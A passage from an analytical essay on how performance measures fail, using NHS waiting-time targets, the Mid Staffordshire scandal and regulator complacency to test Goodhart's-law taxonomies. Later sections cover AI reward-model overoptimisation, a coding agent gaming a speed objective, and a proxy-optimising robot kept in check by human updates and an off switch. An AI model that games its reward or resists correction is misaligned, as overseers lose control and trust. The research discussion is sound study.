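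Patients are one such source. In 2002–03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 acute trusts dealt with 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey reported being dealt with that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%. The gap could have an innocent explanation, since patients may misremember how long they waited. The eight-point rise in the survey suggests that at least part of the improvement was real. *Emergency department crowding*, a review of research, includes a study of 735,588 visits to 15 English hospitals over four years, in which the share of patients who left within four hours rose from 83.9% to 96.3% and the median stay of those admitted to hospital fell by 25 minutes.

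New Zealand provides a clearer example of progress stopping while the official figure kept improving. In 2009 its government set a target for emergency departments to deal with 95% of patients within six hours. *New Zealand’s emergency department target* followed four hospitals from 2006 to 2012 and measured patients' stays in two ways. The reported stay left out time in short-stay units, where hospitals could move patients for observation, and the total stay included it. Reported stays fell after the target was introduced and kept falling in 2011 and 2012, but total stays fell only from 2008 to 2010. Greater use of short-stay units accounted for most of the difference.

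Hospitals had largely met the target by 2012, but the real fall in stays had ended about two years earlier, so it cannot have ended because staff were content with having met the target. They may have run out of ways to treat patients faster, or found it easier to move them. Moving patients was not necessarily a way to game the target, since a bed in a short-stay unit may be better than a chair in a crowded emergency department. But an official who looked only at reported stays would have seen steady progress and had no reason to ask what had changed in 2010.

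### When "target met" reassures the measurer

Bevan and Hood list four possible meanings of a report that an organisation has met its targets:

- performance is what the measurer wants, in measured and unmeasured work alike;
- measured work is good, but at the cost of unacceptably poor performance in the rest;
- the figures are good, but what people did to achieve them defeats the purpose of the targets;
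- the organisation missed its targets and manipulated the data to hide it.

A measurer who knows only that an organisation met its targets cannot tell whether the things those targets leave out are going well or badly. Suppose that 10 of 100 hospitals have dangerous wards, and that nine in ten hospitals meet a waiting-time target whether their wards are safe or not. Of the 90 that meet it, 9 have dangerous wards, the same proportion as among all 100. If some hospitals met the target by taking nurses off the wards, dangerous wards could be more common among the hospitals that met it than among those that missed it.

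Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. They also point out that the very high death rates among children having heart surgery in Bristol in the 1990s would not have lowered the hospital's rating, because the ratings did not cover such deaths. The Department of Health claimed that hospitals had done better in 2002 than in 2001, against tougher standards, but *Do star ratings really reflect hospital performance?* found no clear evidence for this.

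Governments can also have a reason not to check their data. Nobody systematically audited the data behind the ratings, although hospitals supplied much of it themselves. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious reader might call this a "Nelson's eye" game, after the admiral who put a telescope to his blind eye. Ministers who had promised shorter waits stood to lose if auditors found that some of the improvement was false. In the Soviet Union, the officials who supervised factories had an interest in the same success indicators as the factory managers, and they deliberately overlooked the manipulation. When a measurer avoids bad news because its own reputation depends on the figures, it has the same motive as the people it measures, and telling it to be more curious is unlikely to help.

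### Mid Staffordshire

The most serious British case of false reassurance involved Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Between 2005 and 2009 many of its patients were severely neglected, and some went without food, water or help getting to the toilet. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries. The second, a public inquiry that reported in 2013, examined why the trust's board and its overseers had not acted sooner.

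Francis found that the board had concentrated on national waiting-time targets, balancing its budget and winning foundation status, at the expense of acceptable care. The board had plenty of other information, including complaints from patients and relatives, concerns raised by staff, and a comparison published in 2007 that showed the trust had a high death rate. Managers looked for the explanation in how staff had coded diagnoses. Coding errors can distort a death rate, so this was reasonable to check, but the board should also have found out whether the wards were safe.

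Foundation status could have reassured the public too. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, granted it in February 2008 after assessing mainly the trust's finances and governance. Within months the Healthcare Commission, which regulated the quality of care, was investigating the trust because of its death rate. Francis criticised the oversight bodies for failing to share what they knew and for assuming that somebody else was responsible for acting. He also described a culture that gave more weight to good news about the service than to signs of trouble.

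Complacency was only one of several failures in Stafford. The trust had cut staff to save money, and some doctors and nurses were under pressure to move emergency patients within four hours whatever their condition. That haste was a response by the people being measured. The board and the regulators failed as measurers, because the board did not find out what was happening on the wards and the regulators relied on one another. The range of 400 to 1,200 needless deaths that newspapers often reported came from comparing actual deaths with the number that a statistical model predicted. Francis warned against treating it as a count of avoidable deaths.

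Hospitals can act on their own poor results. In 2000 St George's, a London trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.

People had also ignored warnings at hospitals other than Stafford. In 2013 Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the NHS in England, reviewed other trusts with high death rates. The Independent's *Hospital mediocrity isn't the problem* reports that at each one he found long-standing problems that people throughout the NHS had known about. The article adds that when its writer published hospital death rates in the mid-1990s, managers called to ask where the figures had come from, although the NHS had been sending them to every trust since the late 1980s.

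### Looking where the figures are good

According to The King's Fund, England's hospital regulator began sending larger and more expert teams to inspect hospitals in depth after these failures. Inspectors can find things that no target covers, partly because staff talk to them. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from staff.

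Publishing more comparisons is a weaker remedy for complacency. After the Francis report, the NHS issued guidance on publishing consultants' results in ten specialties, partly to identify outliers with high death rates. A surgeon interviewed for *Exploring variation in the use of feedback from national clinical audits* said the department would try hard to address any result that made it look like an outlier. After an earlier report made it look like one for length of stay, the department arranged for more patients to go home at weekends. But the surgeon did not have time to review the comparative data routinely. A department in the middle of such a comparison would get no similar prompt to improve, even if it could do much better.

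Many systems also reduce scrutiny of organisations with good figures, a policy called earned autonomy. England has returned to it, sorting NHS providers into four segments in league tables and giving the best more freedom. According to West Bridgford Wire, the NHS will encourage trusts in the middle segments to learn from the top performers. This may have little effect on managers who prefer not to attract attention. Mannion, who led the research on star ratings, is more worried about the top segment. In *What a performance*, he warns that a highly rated organisation can perform poorly in areas the rating does not cover, and that giving it more freedom could make matters worse.

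Earned autonomy has a sensible purpose, because inspectors are scarce. Suppose a regulator can visit 20 of 100 hospitals a year. Half of the 20 with the worst figures have a serious problem, as do one in ten of the other 80. Visiting the worst 20 uncovers ten problems and misses eight. Visiting 16 of the worst and 4 of the others at random would uncover only about 8.4 in the first year. But the regulator would begin to learn how far it could trust good figures, although 40 visits to hospitals with good figures would take a decade. A regulator that never visits these hospitals saves those inspections but has no way to find out that one in ten has a serious problem.

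### Raising the target every year

Goddard and Smith suggest countering complacency among the measured with targets that rise every year, but such targets also encourage managers to hold back. Bevan and Hood describe the same dilemma. Basing targets on past performance to avoid threshold effects makes the ratchet worse, while setting one target for everybody to avoid the ratchet makes threshold effects worse.

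Rising targets can also wear people out. Li and Evans found this "toxic ambition" in the Ontario system, though only a few people mentioned it, all of whom worked for the agency that set the targets. One asked of networks already exceeding a target, "Isn't that good enough?" Another, a kidney specialist, thought that above a certain level the agency should leave people alone and "stop hammering them". Li and Evans also cite research showing sustained improvement on 89% of the cancer indicators the agency had prioritised over fifteen years. The complaints do not show that the pressure was a mistake overall, since it may have contributed to this improvement.

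A payment for every extra point would avoid the threshold and give the department at 80% as much reason to improve as the one at 88%. However, at £11,000 for every point above 80%, the department at 96% would collect £176,000 for what it was already doing. A bonus at a single threshold would cost £100,000.

Bevan and Hood propose leaving some uncertainty about how the measurer will check performance. Drivers may know where speed cameras are without knowing which ones are working or what speed sets them off. If hospitals did not know whether the bonus required 88% or 95%, a department at 92% would have a reason to keep improving. But its managers would find it harder to plan, and might reasonably object to losing money over a standard they had not been told about.

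### When good enough is good enough

A hospital that stops improving at the target may be making the best use of its money. Suppose that an emergency department sees 50,000 patients a year and 96% leave within four hours. Raising that to 97% would spare 500 people a longer stay, but if the money needed would do more good on the stroke ward, the hospital should spend it there. Each further percentage point may also cost more than the last, because a growing share of the patients who still stay longer than four hours need long observation. An official looking only at the emergency department could not distinguish this decision from complacency, and would have to find out where the money and staff had gone.

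The British government used this approach in its 2004 targets for the Department of Health. According to Smith and colleagues, it kept four achievements from earlier rounds as standards that the NHS had to maintain, including the four-hour limit in emergency departments. It then set new targets to direct effort elsewhere, such as ensuring that by 2008 nobody would wait more than 18 weeks between a family doctor's referral and hospital treatment.

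Maintaining a standard takes effort, and an emergency department can fall below one without losing ambition if more patients arrive and its staff does not grow. In 2010 the government lowered the share of emergency patients that departments had to deal with on time from 98% to 95%. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, published in 2019, the NHS had not met even the lower figure nationally since July 2015. Complacency is not the obvious explanation, because visits had risen from 21.5 million in 2011–12 to 22.9 million in 2015–16.

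For that reason, a measurer that stops pressing for improvement needs to keep watching the figure. The Ontario agency does this for cancer care by reporting annually on indicators it has retired from its quarterly scorecard. Those indicators no longer affect how networks rank, but the agency can still see whether performance has slipped.

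## What the Goodhart classification says about the measurer

A health authority that cancels its visits once hospitals meet a target is putting too little pressure on them. Goodhart's law concerns the opposite case. In Charles Goodhart's original version, an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Garrabrant (2017) argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worked them out in more detail in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They say a Goodhart effect occurs "when optimization causes a collapse of the statistical relationship" between the optimiser's goal and the proxy for it. By this definition, the proxy must first have tracked the goal, and optimisation must have broken the link.

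Manheim and Garrabrant call the measurer the "regulator". The regulator wants states of the world with a high value of the goal, G, but can see only the proxy, M. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold, c, and allows only states in which M is at least c. A university does this when it admits everybody who scores 80 or more on a test. Raising c puts more pressure on the proxy.

### The four types

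In the regressional type, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

M = G + noise

A regulator who selects for a high M selects partly for high G and partly for noise that happened to raise M, so the selected cases are usually worse than they look. Height correlates with basketball ability, for example, but Garrabrant points out that the best player was only 6'3" and that a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact proxy.

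The extremal type occurs because very high values of a proxy may come from conditions unlike those in which people observed its link with the goal. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11" and needed leg braces to walk. In the first of two versions, "model insufficiency", the regulator has learned too simple a rule. Suppose M points on the proxy are worth M − M²/100 points of the goal. Someone who has seen only values up to 10 will think each proxy point is worth about one point of the goal, since 10 proxy points are worth 9. But 80 proxy points are worth only 16, less than the 25 that 50 would bring.

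In a "change of regime", the rule itself differs on either side of a boundary, a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a
G = M + y where M > a

A wind gauge built for speeds up to 40 metres per second might be accurate up to that speed and read 10 too low above it, so x is 0 and y is 10. Someone who uses such gauges to find the windiest sites will end up comparing the inaccurate readings.

In the causal type, the regulator changes something instead of choosing among what is already there. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height goes with basketball skill, and takes up basketball. Selection avoids this problem, because someone looking for tall people can find them among skilled players. Manheim and Garrabrant list three forms. The regulator may intervene on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link in the chain between them, or directly on the proxy, as when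 a teacher alters test scores. They add that this type can occur even when the regulator correctly understood how things worked beforehand. A company may have an excellent model of the wind at a site and still make it inaccurate by building too many windmills, which slow the wind.

The adversarial type brings in another agent with different goals. Aspiring professional players might simply lie about their height. In one version the agent acts without any encouragement, knowing which proxy the regulator will use:

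M(regulator) = G(regulator) + X
M(agent) = G(agent) × X

X raises the regulator's proxy but does nothing for the regulator's goal, and the agent arranges for X to be high wherever the agent gains. If a hospital scores bids partly on presentation, a supplier can take the most care presenting its most profitable product, and the hospital will then tend to choose what suits the supplier. In the other version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the regulator gives the agent the motive. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

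### Who does the optimising

The regressional, extremal and causal models contain only one actor, the regulator, who selects or intervenes, so the measurer is the optimiser. All three effects would occur even if the measured did not react to the measure at all, as a river does not. The classification therefore covers failures by the measurer, who can produce three of the four types without any help from the measured.

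As with the river test, whether someone is a regulator or an agent depends on which relationship we consider. A teacher who uses test scores to follow her pupils' learning and then changes the scores is a regulator spoiling her own measure. If the education authority uses the same scores to judge her, she is an agent, and Manheim and Garrabrant treat the case as adversarial.

The regulator does less than the measurer, though. In the simple model, the regulator sets a threshold or intervenes. There is no later stage at which the regulator looks at a hospital's figure, draws a conclusion about the staff, and considers whether the measure still works.

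Manheim and Garrabrant do describe mistakes in the regulator's understanding. The most familiar is what they call an ignored additional cause:

M = G + X + noise

This is the same sum as observed figure = performance + circumstances + chance. X might be how ill a hospital's patients were on arrival. If a regulator ignores X, the regressional effect gets worse when X varies like ordinary noise, and the effect is extremal when X behaves less regularly.

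Another mistake is to ignore a shared cause. Suppose that rich districts have both newer school buildings and better exam results, although the buildings do nothing for teaching. Building age is then a usable proxy for results across the country. But a regulator who compares schools within one rich district will learn nothing from building age, because wealth doesn't vary there. A regulator may also have too little data to discover the true relationship, or may fail to think ahead.

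The classification includes all these mistakes as reasons why a later selection or intervention goes wrong. If an official concludes that a hospital is bad because they ignored how ill its patients were, and then does nothing, they have made the same mistake but have not produced a Goodhart effect.

### Placing the measurer's failures

The table matches failures from earlier sections with the nearest of the four types.

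| Measurer's failure | Nearest type | What matches | What would complete the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading luck as performance | Regressional | An extreme figure contains luck as well as performance | The measurer selects hospitals or schools by the figure |
| Reading circumstances as performance | Regressional, sometimes extremal | The measurer ignores an additional cause | The measurer selects on the unadjusted figure |
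| Taking the injury rate for the risk of an explosion | Causal | Injuries fell in ways that did not prevent explosions | Injuries and explosion risk had moved together before managers pushed injuries down |
| Keeping a measure after the work has changed | Extremal (change of regime) | The proxy now relates to the goal by a different rule | Pressure on the proxy pushed the work across the boundary |
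| Ranking schools that have all become good | Causal (shared cause) | The schools differ less, so scores say less about which is better | Pressure from the measure made the schools improve |
| Ceasing to ask questions once a target is met | None | | Nothing, unless the measurer avoids bad news on purpose |

Mistaking luck for performance sometimes fits the classification completely. North Carolina gave awards for the largest gains, which favoured very small schools. It selected on a noisy proxy and so selected for noise, which is exactly the regressional type. An official who reads that one hospital has an 8% death rate and takes the figure at face value makes the same statistical mistake without selecting anything. Arguably, picking the worst hospital out of a league table is already a selection. In that case the misreading becomes regressional as soon as the official acts on the choice,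 for example by moving patients from the bottom hospital to the top one.

Even when the classification fits a case completely, it leaves out how the regulator interprets the scores. Two regulators can apply the same pressure and get different results because they read the same data differently. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives an example in which the true value of an option follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. If one option scores 10.5 and another scores −8, their true values must be 0.5 and 2, because 20.5 and −18 are practically impossible. A regulator who takes the scores at face value picks the first option, which is worse, while one who allows for the noise picks the second.

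Texas City fits the causal type only if refineries with fewer injuries also used to have fewer explosions, and nobody at BP seems to have established whether they did. Perhaps they did, because careful management prevents both. The injury rate would then have been a reasonable proxy until BP began to reward it and managers reduced injuries in ways that did not make the towers safer. That would be a Goodhart effect. But if injuries had never had much to do with explosions, BP had merely chosen the wrong measure, which none of the four types covers.

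A measure that has gone out of date closely resembles a change of regime. When gynaecologists moved simple cases to an outpatient clinic, the relationship between the day-case rate and good care changed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, though, selection on the proxy moves the system into the new regime, whereas the gynaecologists had adopted a better technique. Similarly, the Dutch clear-up rate fell partly because more people were committing crimes in groups, and they weren't doing so to influence police statistics. The gynaecology case would fit the model fully if the health authority had rewarded a low day-case rate and the department had moved patients to the clinic for that reason.

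The reading test that no longer ranked a city's schools can fully meet the definition even though nobody was harmed. As the weaker schools caught up, the correlation between a school's score and its true quality fell from 0.98 to 0.45. If the league table drove them to improve, optimisation caused the relationship to collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant give almost the same example under shared causes, and point out that the outcome need not be worse. In their example, a teacher trains pupils in test-taking skills that help with two different tests, and afterwards the scores on the two tests agree less. The measurer fails later, if the city goes on publishing the ranking, and none of the types in the classification describes that failure.

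Complacency fits the classification worst, since it is a lack of pressure, and reducing pressure is one of the standard remedies for Goodhart effects. To avoid the extremal type, Garrabrant recommends choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that the option is unlike familiar ones. *Embedded Agency* describes a chooser that picks at random from, say, the top-scoring tenth of a trusted set of plans. If the proxy overrates the plans in the set by 1 point on average, the plans this chooser picks are overrated by at most 10 points on average, because in the worst case all the error lies in that tenth. Choosing from the top hundredth would raise the limit to 100. A regulator who follows this advice will deliberately accept less than the best available score, and may look the same to outsiders as a complacent one.

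Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends setting a standard to reach instead of a figure to maximise, but warns that this can allow complacency. His example is emissions credits, where countries that had met their targets had no further reason to attempt ambitious projects. One cause of failure he lists is that a "formerly useful measure is applied despite lacking current validity", and he advises setting a review date for each measure in advance.

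Avoiding a check in order to keep a proxy good comes close to the causal type. Garrabrant tentatively gives the example of a person who avoids the doctor because hearing nothing about one's health is a proxy for being healthy. Similarly, a government that avoids auditing flattering waiting times is acting to keep the proxy good, which does nothing for patients. An authority that cancels visits because it sincerely believes all is well is not trying to protect a proxy.

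*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes the list of regressional, extremal and causal failures as complete for a single agent. It adds failures that involve several agents but explicitly leaves out problems without over-optimisation, such as a system that learns prejudice from its training data. It calls these problems "more basic failures of system design".

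### Whether the regressional type belongs

The most detailed published criticism of the classification is a blog post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, which mainly argues that the regressional type isn't what Goodhart's law was about. If average basketball ability rises with height across the whole range of heights, then height is as imperfect a guide among tall people as among short ones, and the relationship hasn't collapsed. The critic would keep the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that any imperfect proxy brings.

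The objection depends heavily on what "collapse" means. Suppose that hospitals' scores and their true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.9, and that an authority selects the top 1% by score. Among the selected hospitals, the correlation falls to only about 0.54. But their true quality averages 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 if the authority could have selected on quality itself. The authority therefore gets nine tenths of the possible benefit by using the score, even if the weaker correlation counts as a collapse.

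Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign. They prove that when the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation falls to zero as selection becomes more extreme, while the goal keeps rising without limit. Garrabrant made much the same point informally in 2017, calling the regressional type by far the most benign and advising choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway.

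The result changes if very large errors are fairly common. If clerks occasionally misplace a decimal point, so that a hospital's score comes out ten times too high, an authority that looks for the very best score will mostly find misplaced decimal points. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that when extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score can go with lower quality among the top scorers. They estimate that, even with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half can be counter-productive. The critic's objection therefore holds when very large errors are rare, but not for noise in general. Luck rarely causes very large errors in a hospital's death rate, at least when the hospital has plenty of patients, so selecting on the rate does limited harm, and less than believing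 it does.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a similar limit to the regressional type in language models. Researchers trained models to get high scores from one automatic scorer, the proxy, and checked the results with a second scorer that stood in for the goal. The second score rose at first and then fell. If the noise in the proxy followed a bell curve, the regressional type would only have made the second score rise more slowly than the first, so the paper attributes the fall mainly to the extremal type.

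*trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay on management, would narrow the law further by returning to Goodhart's original wording, which restricts it to statistical regularities that somebody uses for control. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox, the number of cases is the outcome itself and remains a good measure. Errors in the count are a real but separate problem. A reader objected that officials know only the number of detected cases, which they could lower by testing less. Under the essay's definition, most misinterpretation and the regressional type would fall outside Goodhart's law.

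Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that Goodhart never set out his law formally and that their categories do not match what he originally discussed.

### Overlaps and rival schemes

The critic in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* also found the adversarial type too broad to be very useful. The other types are statistical while the adversarial type depends on agents, so it is hard to show that the four do not overlap and leave no gaps. The critic later accepted this mixture as probably the best anyone could do. Manheim replied below the post that the joint paper had already described the adversarial type as less clear than the others. He added that failures with several agents are the single-agent kinds, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

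The types overlap in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate two of them. If longer answers are better only up to a point, a scorer that rewards length produces an extremal effect. If long answers tend to be good because informative answers run long, padding an answer does not improve it, and the effect is causal. An engineer who saw the padded answers could not easily tell which effect had produced them.

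The meanings of the labels have also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional type as a correlation that weakens under optimisation, and gives the example of a coding agent that is told to make a program fast and writes code nobody can maintain. That example doesn't involve random noise, so it fits more naturally under Garrabrant's extremal type. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) likewise uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks down at the optimum. Readers therefore have to check how a recent paper defines the word.

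*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the four types with a single mechanism, "proxy failure", in which a regulator rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy and so creates pressure that drives the proxy away from the goal. Its main example is Hanoi in 1902, where the French authorities paid for rats' tails and residents began to farm rats. The agents need not be people or have intentions, but they must have some feedback to respond to. If an official misreads a hospital's death rate, that is not a proxy failure in this sense until the official does something to the hospital.

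A scheme that sorts failures by how the measurer's beliefs went wrong has more room for the measurer. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 post from the organisation Convergence Analysis, separates three ways in which a person's picture of cause and effect can fail:

- it was wrong from the start (a learning failure);
- it was right at first but out of date by the time the person acted (a transfer failure);
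- it would have been right if the person's own action had not upset it (a non-interference failure).

BP's belief about injuries and explosions would be a learning failure if the two had never been related. An authority would commit a transfer failure if it cut a gynaecology department's budget because the department's day-case rate was falling. The crowded windmills are a case of non-interference. The post also sorts errors by whether they concern what causes what, the form of the relationship, or chance. One error about chance is to act on an unusual figure, see it return to normal and credit the action, as the health authority did after sending advisers to its worst hospital.

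Under this scheme a measure can go out of date without any optimisation, so it accommodates ossification better than the four types do. But it doesn't separate transfer failures caused by a change in the world from those caused by somebody working against the measurer. Dutch vandals and cobra breeders would fall into the same category, although an official would deal with them quite differently. Mateusz also attributes every Goodhart problem to a misunderstanding of causes, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant say that the causal type can occur without one. And a Goodhart failure still has to begin with an intervention that disappoints, so there is no category for an authority that meets its target and does nothing.

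## Whether a classification of proxy failure should include the measurer's errors

None of the four Goodhart types covers an official who misreads an accurate death rate and files it away, or an authority that stops asking questions once its hospitals have met a target. Anyone who sets Smith's list beside those types could turn this into an objection, the omission argument:

1. Classifications of Goodhart's law cover only failures that optimisation causes.
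2. Misreading, neglect and complacency can ruin a proxy without any optimisation.
3. People use these classifications as checklists of how proxies fail.
4. The checklist is therefore incomplete.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs some qualification.

### Testing the premises

The claim about optimisation is nearly right. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as something that optimisation causes, and add that its importance depends on how strongly someone optimises the proxy. But in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant also advises readers on how to interpret a score. Someone who only wants to pick the best option can take the one with the highest score. Garrabrant advises anyone who also wants to know how good that option is to calculate the goal's expected value given the score, or to check the score against a second proxy with independent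 errors. An official who statistically shrinks a hospital's reported death rate from 8% to an estimate of 5.9% is calculating an expected value of this kind. The post has no comparable advice for outdated measures or complacency.

John and colleagues, whose theory of proxy failure requires a regulator to reward or select agents, discuss faulty inference in an appendix. They call inference problems that lead to no action "of minor interest" and argue that acting on a faulty inference makes the measure worse. But such an action can do harm without making the measure worse. If a health authority misreads a clinic's missed-appointment rate and replaces the manager, the manager loses a job for no good reason, even though the rate is still as good a guide to attendance as it was before.

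The clinic also shows that "ruin" is ambiguous in the omission argument. A thermometer is no less accurate when a nurse misreads it or stops looking at it. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" to mean that a proxy diverges from its goal, and in that sense only the outdated measure has failed. Misreading and complacency don't change the proxy, but they leave the measurer with a false belief about the work or no idea how it is going. The omission argument therefore works only against a classification meant to cover failures of measurement in this wider sense.

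There is little evidence about whether people use the four types as a checklist. *Goodhart Taxonomy* encourages them to, since it opens with a quick reference and gives a remedy for each type. *Proxy failures in practice* (Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on John and colleagues' paper, argues that the idea of proxy failure can sharpen applied research, so some researchers want to use such frameworks to diagnose real cases. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), however, accurately describes the four types as ways in which systems overoptimise for an objective. None of these sources shows what an official does with the list when a measure has misled them.

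### Whether the objection is fair

Manheim and Garrabrant could fairly reply that they set out to classify only overoptimisation. Garrabrant also wrote that there were "at least" four mechanisms, which leaves room for others. But he was describing mechanisms by which proxies break "when you optimize for them", so a fifth would have to involve optimisation too. An official can misread a death rate without optimising for it, so that mistake would not belong on the list. It would be better to list the measurer's errors separately than to add them as a fifth type, because a version of Goodhart's law that included complacency would cover both too much pressure and too little.

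Misreading, ossification and complacency have causes that help us predict where they will occur. Officials are most likely to mistake luck for performance where there are few cases, as in small schools. Measures go out of date fastest where the work changes quickly, and complacency does most harm where good figures exempt people from inspection. A critic could fairly object that a class that also included typing mistakes and lost reports would amount to "human error", which explains nothing. But Manheim and Garrabrant's own classification includes human errors, such as a regulator overlooking a shared cause, and is still informative.

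Psychologists already have a class for problems caused by the measurer. *Measurement Schmeasurement* introduces the term "questionable measurement practices" for researchers' decisions about measurement that raise doubts about a study's conclusions. For example, a researcher might drop three awkward questions from a depression questionnaire without saying so. The problem can arise without any change in how respondents behave. The class is useful because it suggests a remedy, which is for researchers to report such decisions clearly so that readers can judge how far they threaten the study's validity.

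### Harm without optimisation

The most serious reply is that these errors, though real, matter mainly because they let optimisation continue unchecked. If nobody at a hospital were trying to meet a target, the authority's inattention might do little harm.

A passive system shows that this is not true in general. Suppose a waterworks may draw from a river only when at least 10 cubic metres of water pass each second, to leave enough for the fish. Officials based the permit on the height of the water at an upstream gauge, where 1.0 metre meant a flow of 10 cubic metres per second. Silt then raises the river bed by 20 centimetres, so 1.0 metre now means a flow of perhaps 7, but nobody updates the permit. The waterworks follows the permit and draws water when it should not, and fish die. The river has not responded to the gauge, and nobody has tried to raise the reading.

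The permit selects on a proxy, since it allows pumping only above a threshold height. But silt, not selection, changed the relationship between height and flow. Selecting harder, by raising the threshold to 1.2 metres, would protect the fish again, whereas in a Goodhart effect, selecting harder on the proxy usually widens the gap between proxy and goal.

Engineers on the same river could misread three dry years as a lasting change, or simply become complacent, and stop maintaining the flood banks. A flood could then do serious damage even though no optimiser was involved.

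The reply is more persuasive when those being measured respond strongly to the measure. When NHS hospitals moved part of the wait to before the first consultation, officials who looked only at the official waiting time could not see that part. Maintaining the measure better would have mattered there because the hospitals were under pressure to improve the figure.

### Updating an incomplete proxy

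Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain formally why upkeep matters under pressure. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. The human cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in the robot's objective, which is the proxy. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise the included features only by lowering others.

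Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement quality.

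Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, and that none can fall below zero. If the system uses all the available attention and treats the two features in each pair alike, it moves down this table:

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
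| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value peaks at 20 and then falls below where it began. Anyone watching only the proxy would have no reason to step in.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually make the human worse off if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. A lower minimum allows a greater loss. In the example, if diversity and well-being could not fall below 3, the true value would end at 18.8, still better than at the start.

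The outcome changes if the human looks at the world at regular intervals and can then change the proxy or switch the robot off. At each check the human works out the sensitivity of every feature, which for a small increase in that feature is

sensitivity = gain in true value ÷ extra resources used.

In the example, a feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). Revenue and quality start at 1/2, while diversity and well-being start at 1/14, so the designers were right to begin with revenue and quality. When all four features reach 5, each has a sensitivity of 1/10 and the human should stop the robot. Beyond that point, diversity and well-being matter more, and pursuing the original proxy makes the outcome worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy made of the most sensitive features guarantees an improvement as long as the world stays close to its state when the human last checked.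 By checking repeatedly, the human can keep making such improvements until the most sensitive features tie in sensitivity.

This guarantee rests on strong assumptions, besides some technical ones about the smoothness of the functions and diminishing returns:

- The human sees the whole state of the world, including the features missing from the proxy, and knows how much each one matters.
- The robot is efficient, so it never gives up an omitted feature without gaining something in the proxy. A wasteful robot could destroy well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, and the only safe course would be to switch it off at once.
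- The robot works slowly compared with the time between checks. If the human approves the proxy when revenue and quality are at 3, and they have reached 7 by the next check, the whole benefit has gone.
- The robot accepts a new proxy or the off switch.

A health authority uses proxies because it cannot see the whole state of the world. It could partly compensate by inspecting work that no target covers, but the theorem does not give the number of inspections needed.

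Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that is not allowed to change the omitted features. This prevents the loss, but in the example it also prevents any gain, because revenue and quality are already equal, and diversity and well-being take up nearly all the attention. Combining the two methods works better. The robot could first trade revenue against diversity while leaving the other two features alone, and then trade quality against well-being. Each pair would move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and the true value would reach 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, such a combination converges on the best possible state.

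In this model the proxy goes out of date because the robot succeeds in raising it. A human who fails to update it is therefore letting optimisation run unchecked, which is consistent with the reply. Still, with the same robot and initial proxy, the human gains by checking and loses by not checking, so it makes sense to treat the missing check as a separate failure. The theorem does not apply to the river, where silt changed the relationship without any optimisation.

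Readers who know the paper only from citations might miss the part about updating. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, cites it among works that discuss limiting optimisation power to reduce the risks of a badly specified objective, and separately lists methods for learning objectives from people.

### Frameworks with more room for the measurer

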